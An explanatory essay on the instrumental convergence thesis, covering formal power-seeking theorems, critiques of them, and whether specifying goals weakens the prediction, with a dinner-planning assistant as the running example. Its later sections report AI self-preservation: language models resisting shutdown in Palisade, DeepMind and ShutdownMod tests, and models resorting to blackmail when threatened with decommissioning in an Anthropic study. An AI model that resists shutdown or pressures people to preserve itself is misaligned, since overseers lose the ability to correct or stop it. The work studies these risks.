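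Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It claims that some subgoals make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal (the goal it pursues for its own sake) across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue something that helps with most of its goals without feeling one, as people do when they file tax returns.

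The arguments for three of these subgoals each depend on a causal claim, which can fail.

| Subgoal | Causal claim | Example of when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | The agent's later actions will help to bring about the end | Someone else would do the job just as well |
| Keeping the same final goal | The agent will do more for this goal later if it still has it | A partner will only cooperate if the agent changes its goal |
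| Acquiring resources | Extra resources allow actions that make the end more likely | Getting them costs more than they add |

The chess example makes the first claim look stronger than it is. A robot that is switched off isn't playing chess, by definition, because being switched on is part of its playing. Guarding the plug beforehand is a separate event and only a means to playing. The assistant's goal, by contrast, is a dinner for Ana, which doesn't have to involve the assistant. If Tom takes over the arrangements, the dinner can go ahead with the assistant switched off.

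A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit the resources an agent could use. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count. Each check helps less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as checking has no relevant downside and nothing else would do more for its goal. An assistant could similarly keep ringing the restaurant to confirm Ana's table, but the restaurant might get annoyed and cancel the booking. Bostrom's example excludes that kind of downside.

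### When taking resources pays

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state the argument about resources as a set of theorems. Their model universe has separate regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there. Its utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions:

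*U*(*s*) = Σ*ᵢ* *U*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ)

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if *U*ᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Anything it does in such a region only serves its goals elsewhere. A *cheap lunch* is a way of getting new resources from a region without permanently using up any others. Solar panels are an example because building them uses energy that they later replace.

Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without resources from this one. Suppose a cheap lunch here would supply what the agent needs for a strategy elsewhere that is worth more than *u*. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from this region, because the agent gets more than *u* plus its fixed utility for the region if it takes the resources, and at most that sum if it doesn't.

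The result also covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. Suppose the agent can get 10 points of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 13 with them. It will take the resources if the state of the region can change its utility by less than 3 points. If the region could change its utility by 5 points, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and values them more in some regions than in others. If it is indifferent to one region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it sets some bits there to 1 and burns others, leaving at most one 0. Burning bits is a means to its end of having more 1s. People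 who lived in the region and wanted some other pattern of bits would not get it in either case.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant resources elsewhere need not stop a powerful agent from taking Earth's as well. They are replying to the physicist Frank Tipler, who has argued that such agents would leave humanity alone because of that abundance. To defend his conclusion, one would have to show that the agent would lose more by taking Earth's resources than it would gain. Others have suggested that intelligent agents would prefer to trade with people, which the model predicts only while trade gives the agent more than force would.

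These theorems show what an agent will do if its utility function meets certain conditions, but not how many utility functions meet them. They also assume an agent that always finds the best strategy and is separate from the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this separation makes self-preservation awkward to model. They could represent the agent's death only indirectly, for example as a state in which its actions no longer have an effect.

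### Counting goals

Alexander Turner and his co-authors found a way to count goals. The idea is easiest to see in a small tree, in which an agent has two actions:

- *Stop* leads to outcome *a*, with no further choices.
- *Continue* leads to a choice among outcomes *b*, *c* and *d*.

The agent cares only about which outcome it ends up with. Suppose we don't know its goal and think each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. Stopping is optimal if that outcome is *a*, and continuing is optimal if it is *b*, *c* or *d*, so continuing is optimal for 3 goals in 4. Counting complete rankings gives the same answer, since 18 of the 24 put something other than *a* at the top.

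This result depends on the shape of the tree, not on what the outcomes are. If *a* is best under some goal, swapping the values of *a* and *b* gives a goal for which continuing is optimal, and swapping *a* with *c* or with *d* gives two more. Continuing is a causal means to each of *b*, *c* and *d*, even if the agent doesn't value having a choice.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version for Markov decision processes, the model of states, actions and rewards used in reinforcement learning. The paper compares the futures open to an agent from different states. One state's futures contain a "copy" of another's if relabelling the states would turn the second set into part of the first. In the tree, the three futures after continuing contain a copy of the single future after stopping. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026)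 explains, the theorem concerns two actions that lead into regions the agent wouldn't otherwise reach. If the first region contains a copy of the second, moving into the first tends to be optimal.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

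*V*\* is the total reward an optimal agent would expect from *s*, and *γ* is the discount rate. Subtracting *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, leaves only the reward the agent can still affect. The fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose the reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches. Then the power of *a* is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of the point where the agent chooses among *b*, *c* and *d* is 3/4, the average of the highest of three. (This equals the share of goals for which continuing is optimal. With rewards drawn in this way, the chance that the reward for *a* is below the highest of the other three is the same as the average of that highest reward.)

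Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have a similar structure, because a running agent can reach many states while one that has been shut down stays in a single state. So the theorem supports the prediction about self-preservation whether or not AI systems have a human-like fear of death.

### What "most goals" means

The theorem applies to any probability distribution over goals, not just one in which every goal is equally likely. We swap the outcomes in every possible way and count how many of the resulting distributions favour each action. If we are certain that the agent wants *a*, swapping the outcomes gives three other distributions, in which we are certain that it wants *b*, *c* or *d*. Continuing is optimal under those three, but stopping is optimal under the one we believe.

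So to use the theorem to predict what a particular agent will do, we also need a reason to think its goal is typical in this sense. Developers don't choose goals by shuffling outcomes. If they successfully train an assistant to want to shut down when asked, its goal is one of the exceptions. Turner and colleagues recognise that power depends on the distribution, and note that some even give the most power to a state the agent can never leave.

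The 3-in-4 result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the point where it chooses among *b*, *c* and *d* has its own reward, drawn the same way as the others. An agent that cared only about its next reward would then be equally likely to stop or continue.

Results about optimal agents also may not hold for trained ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, but he has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this as a reason for caution and leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

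### Would the agent actually pursue these things?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that resources, technology and so on would be useful for an agent to *have* with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to *pursue* them. Only the second claim predicts what an agent will do. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail.

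Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the agent wants. That seems right about some drawbacks, such as having to deceive people when the agent dislikes doing so. It is less convincing about the time and energy a task takes, since a more capable agent might need less of both whatever it wanted.

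Gallow then looks at which choices would be rational for an agent with randomly selected desires. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each action over the other. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources. This doesn't refute the thesis, which is about what is likely, so Gallow also calculates probabilities. He finds that random desires make an agent more likely to choose actions that:

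- leave less to chance
- preserve its current desires
- give it more choices later.

Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources. The bias towards later choices agrees with the four-outcome tree, but having more choices isn't the same as having more resources. If the assistant spends its whole budget holding tables at three restaurants, it will have more choices on Friday but less money. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

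Agents may also have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. If the assistant wants the dinner to go well but also wants to shut down whenever the manager asks, staying on against her wishes would help the dinner but defeat the second goal. To predict what it will do, we need to know how much weight it gives each goal.

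Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction, partly because it isn't always clear which of two options gives an agent more power. For example, money might be more useful for holding a dinner, and the trust of Ana's team more useful for keeping it a secret. Tarsney thinks the claim is more informative about agents that are close to absolute power. That makes sense, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would have more power than its rivals whatever it wanted.

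### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Even supporters of the thesis accept exceptions to goal preservation. Omohundro and Bostrom mention agents that drop part of their utility function because it takes up too much storage. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro also describes an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets others see it, to deter them from attacking.

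Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject goal preservation as one of these subgoals. They argue that the usual requirement to take the means to one's ends applies only to the ends one has, so an agent doesn't violate it by abandoning a goal. Someone who no longer wants to be a doctor, for example, isn't irrational for not applying to medical school.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that his argument concerns the agent's reasons when it decides whether to change its goal, and at that point it still has the goal. If the assistant wants Ana's dinner to happen and expects to cancel the dinner if its goal changes, then allowing the change makes the dinner less likely. Gallow's finding of a bias towards desire preservation supports this reply, because his agents choose according to the desires they have when they decide.

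The disagreement is therefore about whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to judge a change of goal by its current goal. An expected-utility maximiser does this by definition whenever the change is one of its options. People don't always do this, and it is less clear that every capable AI system must.

### An end that is fixed in advance

According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), research on how instrumental goals emerge and how to control them has mostly not examined what kind of thing they are. The formal work also assumes that the agent's end is fixed and fully described before the agent starts looking for means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the agent a utility for every state of every region, Turner and colleagues give each state a reward, and Gallow assigns a number to every way the world could be. Their probability distributions represent what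 an observer doesn't know about the agent's goal. In the four-outcome tree, we don't know which outcome the agent values most, but the agent does and chooses its first action accordingly.

Omohundro comes closer to describing an agent that is unclear about its end. In his talk, he says that designers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, so the system will try to clarify them before it modifies itself, because later versions might otherwise not serve the same goals. But such a system is finding out what its goals already are in order to achieve them, not deciding what they should include.

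Bostrom observes that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, and want their beliefs about them to be able to change. His artificial agents have goals that leave very little to specify, such as calculating the decimals of pi or counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The manager's request for a farewell dinner leaves much more open, and the assistant may start work before anyone has decided whether the dinner will include a speech.

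## Does specifying a goal weaken the prediction of common instrumental subgoals?

Suppose the manager decides she wants a meal and a speech on Friday, with all seven people there, for no more than £200. The assistant's goal is now much more specific than "a farewell dinner for Ana". Whether the assistant also has less reason to stay switched on or gather resources depends on what the added details do.

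### How a specification could weaken the prediction

The parts of an end depend on the end. The assistant adopts the subgoal "speech given" because the manager wants a speech, and a speech isn't part of winning at chess or calculating the decimals of pi. All three jobs need electricity, but they have no parts in common. So if most of an agent's subgoals specify its end or name parts of it, most of them will differ from the subgoals of agents with other ends.

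That limits how much two agents' subgoals will overlap, but it doesn't refute the instrumental convergence thesis, which requires only some common subgoals. Nine of the assistant's ten subgoals could concern food, speeches and seating, and the tenth could still be to keep itself running.

A specification can also rule out means. If the manager sets a limit of £200, the assistant still has a use for money but can't hire an expensive caterer, however much that would improve the evening. David Thorstad gives a similar example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that predictions of catastrophe depend on how much power an agent would pursue and how much it would harm others to get it.

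Each clause excludes only the means it covers, however. The budget wouldn't stop the assistant from asking for access to everyone's calendar.

An ordinary task-network planner is more restricted, since it would never raise money for the dinner unless a method included that step. But this restriction has little to do with how exactly the goal is specified. Task insertion would remove it, and agents built on language models don't have it.

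### Why a specified end still needs means

A dinner with a speech still needs food, guests and someone to arrange them. It is also at least as hard to achieve as a dinner where a speech is optional.

Specifying a goal more narrowly can make the means to it more valuable. Suppose three restaurants each have an independent 1/2 chance of having a free table on Friday. If any of them would do, an assistant that doesn't book has a 7/8 chance of finding a table. If the manager insists on one particular restaurant, the chance is only 1/2. A reliable booking would add 1/8 to the chance of success in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

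Some specifications give an agent a reason to control things that didn't matter before. If the dinner has to be a surprise, the assistant has a reason to influence what Ana hears during the week.

A specification can even make continued operation part of the goal. Suppose the manager asks this assistant to answer the team's questions itself until Friday night. That is a maintenance goal, and the assistant can't satisfy it while switched off. If she had asked only for somebody to answer the questions, Tom could take over, and the assistant's operation would be just a means. Her narrower request gives the assistant a stronger reason to keep running, because nobody else could satisfy it. But this wouldn't be *instrumental* convergence, and she could remove the reason by changing her request.

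### Changing the four-outcome tree

In the earlier four-outcome tree, stopping leads to *a* and continuing leads to a choice among *b*, *c* and *d*, so continuing is best for three out of four goals. The next table shows how that fraction changes when a specification excludes some outcomes and the rest remain equally likely to be best.

| Outcomes the specification allows | Probability that continuing is best |
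|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* | 3/4 |
| *a* and *b* | 1/2 |
| *b*, *c* and *d* | 1 |
| *a* only | 0 |

Narrowing the end can therefore make continuing less likely or more likely. There are six ways to narrow four outcomes to two. Three keep *a* and give continuing a probability of 1/2, and the other three exclude *a* and give it a probability of 1. The average is 3/4, the same as before narrowing. A more specific end weakens the prediction only if it favours the outcomes that stopping leads to, as "arrange the dinner and then shut down" would.

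*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a similar bound for a small environment with one shutdown state, in which the agent can do nothing more. For any reward function, avoiding that state maximizes average reward over time in at least three-quarters of the versions produced by relabelling the states. The earlier theorem guaranteed only half. The bound rises when the environment offers more alternatives to shutdown, so specifying a goal arbitrarily would weaken the prediction even less in a richer world than it does in the tree.

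The manager may not choose among the four outcomes until after the assistant has taken its first action. The assistant can then deliver what she wants with probability 3/4 if it continued, but only 1/4 if it stopped. An agent that already knew its goal would stop in the one case in four where *a* was best, but an agent that doesn't know does better to continue every time. Leaving the goal unspecified therefore gives the agent more reason to keep its options open. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the agent loses less than half the value of success by doing so, since 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

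The calculation changes if the manager asks the assistant to stop, because her request is evidence about what she wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* uses this point against the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it kept running. An agent that cares about people's preferences may no longer prefer to keep running once someone has asked it to stop. If the request raised the probability of *a* from 1/4 to 9/10, the assistant should stop. This works only if the assistant's end is to do what the manager wants, because an agent that wanted *b* for its own sake would learn nothing from her request about how good *b* was.

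Carissa Cullen and her co-authors have trained agents to be neutral about how long they run. Such an agent effectively picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time. If stopping and continuing led to runs of two different lengths, it would continue with probability 1/2. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this can make the agent much less useful. In a simple game, an agent free to extend its run collects more coins, and the game's designer can make the gap as large as they like. The objection seems fair for the dinner, since the manager doesn't want an assistant that might stop on Wednesday for no reason.

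Developers mostly give a system its goals by training it rather than by writing them down. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent whose training settles which rewards it pursues in familiar situations and leaves every possibility equally likely in unfamiliar ones. If the four outcomes were new to this agent, training would have no effect on the tree. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that this is implausible, because today's models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

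That is a good reply to the assumption of equal likelihood, but it leaves some doubt about which goal a system has. Tarsney makes the more modest point that training a capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deploying a system that it won't seek power. Specifying a goal carefully reduces that doubt only if we have reason to think the system has adopted the goal.

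### Goals about how things happen

Ana's team may care not only how the evening turns out, but also who cooks and whether anyone lies to her. Goals like these rank whole *histories*, which are sequences of events that can include the agent's own actions.

Suppose the agent in the tree can take one of three actions after it stops, none of which affects the outcome. If its goal ranks only outcomes, the choice among these actions doesn't matter, and the probability that continuing is best is still 3/4. If its goal ranks histories, it has six to rank, three that start with stopping and three that start with continuing. If each history is equally likely to be best, the probability that continuing is best falls to 1/2.

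Alexander Turner has compared several types of goal in this way, and a slightly larger example shows the difference. An agent first chooses whether to continue or stop, then takes one of two actions on each of three days. If it chose to continue, each action turns a light red or green. If it chose to stop, the light stays off whatever it does.

| What the goal ranks | Possibilities after stopping | Possibilities after continuing | Probability that continuing is best |
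|---|---|---|---|
| The light on the last day | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The light on all three days | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The light and the agent's actions on all three days | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

Turner and colleagues' theorems about rewards for states are closest to the top row, at least when the agent cares about its long-run average reward. If the goal ranks everything that happens to the light, continuing becomes more attractive, because control over the light now matters every day. If the goal also ranks the agent's own actions, the tendency disappears. Turner concludes that the best behaviour for a randomly chosen goal of this last type would look like random twitching.

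Very few ends that people specify are like that. Nobody at the dinner cares which useless action the assistant performs after it has stopped. A rule against misleading Ana concerns the assistant's actions, but the assistant can follow it and still need a table, money and time. The bottom row is more useful for showing that the prediction depends on agents choosing actions for their consequences.

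### Limits that a means takes from the larger plan

Even when nobody has ruled out a means, the end it serves may restrict how an agent should pursue it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, illustrate this with someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but minds a great deal if it melts while they are out buying the cocoa powder. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore includes an implicit limit, that it should not make the rest of the baking harder.

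In their next example, a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, so baking a cake is a means to that success. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow and shares the kitchen with other chefs, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients and to put the eggs back where the others will find them. All the chefs need clean plates and counter space. Hoarding plates would make sense if this cake were the chef's final goal, but because the cake is a means to the restaurant's success, the chef should leave plates for everyone.

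The same reasoning applies to Ana's dinner, where the assistant shouldn't spend the whole £200 on a deposit because the team also has to eat. So the fact that resources are useful for many purposes doesn't by itself show that an agent will acquire as many as it can.

The limits come from having a larger end to serve, so they apply whether a subgoal is a means to that end or a part of it. The speech, for example, is part of the dinner, and it too should leave time for the meal.

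They also protect only what that larger end needs. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. They answer that an agent could avoid interfering with the resources that nearly everyone finds useful, and so mostly avoid interfering with anyone's goals. As a direction for research, they suggest building an AI system whose top-level goals are all limited in this way, with no final goal above them. They hope that such a system would be *corrigible*, roughly meaning that it would let people correct it or switch it off. But the chef shares plates because doing so helps the restaurant, and it isn't clear what similar reason an agent would have without a final goal.

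Training may also turn a means into an end. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The goal of opening chests no longer limits how many keys such an agent collects.

### The dispute over shutdown tests in 2025

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some language models had prevented a shutdown to finish a task. Each model had to request and solve a series of maths problems, one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model still answered later problems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the study grew to more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, with some models resisting in up to 97% of trials.

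How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs in the original condition. When the prompt asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

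Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that ambiguous instructions explain such results better than a motive to survive. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times per condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, so a run in which the model looked at a file before allowing the shutdown would count as noncompliant.

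| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in the last three conditions, over about 500 runs each.

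The user wanted the model to answer the problems and to allow shutdown, and the instruction about priority specified what to do when it couldn't do both. So the result is direct evidence that specifying an end can remove the tendency to pursue a particular means. It may overstate the effect of priority alone, because the new wording also included an instruction to keep requesting problems. In some earlier runs, Gemini had requested no problems because it took that to be the way to accept shutdown.

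The bottom row works much like the bypass test. Once the model had submitted its answers, staying on could no longer help with the task, and the model stopped every time. We would expect this if staying on was only a means to completing the task.

Palisade published follow-up tests at about the same time and found that clearer instructions didn't always remove the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own version of the test and found that those prompts reduced resistance less than their own did. A Palisade researcher has since agreed with them that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said that Palisade had never attributed it to a general motive to survive.

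Readers of the Google DeepMind post argued about whether this matters for instrumental convergence. One commenter wrote that an agent doesn't need a lasting desire to survive, because it could work out in each new task that being shut down would get in the way. One of the investigators called this *narrow* instrumental convergence, as distinct from a *general* tendency to self-preservation that carries over between tasks. The commenter is right that Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments need only the narrow kind. But the difference affects how much a specification can achieve, because if staying on matters only for the current task, someone who controls the task can add a clause that gives shutdown priority. The commenter replied, in effect, that nobody can add a clause for every unwanted means. The investigator hoped that one broad clause would be enough, such as a ban on anything the developers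 would reject if they fully understood it. These tests can't settle that, because their clauses named shutdown explicitly.

Another reader cited an Anthropic study as evidence that models resist shutdown even without an assigned goal. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models in that study used blackmail in 79% to 96% of runs when threatened with decommissioning in a simulated company. It also notes that such experiments show the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

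A further test would be to tell a model, partway through its task, that another system will finish the work just as well. If staying on is only a means to getting the work done, the model's resistance to shutdown should disappear without any instruction about priority. If the resistance continues, the model might be treating its own work as part of the goal, or valuing staying on separately from the task.

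### Newer tests

In December 2025, Palisade extended its tests from text to a robot. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports some resistance there too, although the robot's instructions allowed shutdown.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of partly finished tasks and observed what each model did next. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from an authorised operator. Two of the three settings used benchmark tasks, one in software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and the other in command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2). The third, SWE-chat, used conversations with real developers. The lower part of the table gives the reasons a separate model identified in the non-compliant responses.

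| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance, all models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Highest rate for one model | 3.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| Reason: the task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| Reason: nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Reason: the request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| No stated reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

These rates are far below Palisade's highest, but the tests differ too much to show a decline over time. In each setting, finishing the task was the stated reason for between a quarter and a third of the non-compliant responses, which fits the narrow kind of convergence. But a stated reason may not be what caused the response, and half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench included no reason.

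The researchers worded the request in six ways. In every setting, the rate was lowest when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. This also fits the prediction, because once nobody wants the work finished, finishing it is no longer a reason to keep running. In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, however, the rates were lowest when the message said that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

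Removing the signature check raised non-compliance for every model on at least one of the two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5. Refusing an unverified request can be correct, however. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised requests in files the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 in only one. An assistant that should stop for the manager but not for a stranger has a more specific goal than one that should stop for anybody, and it needs an extra means, a way to tell who is asking. It may still fail to stop when it has that means. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.
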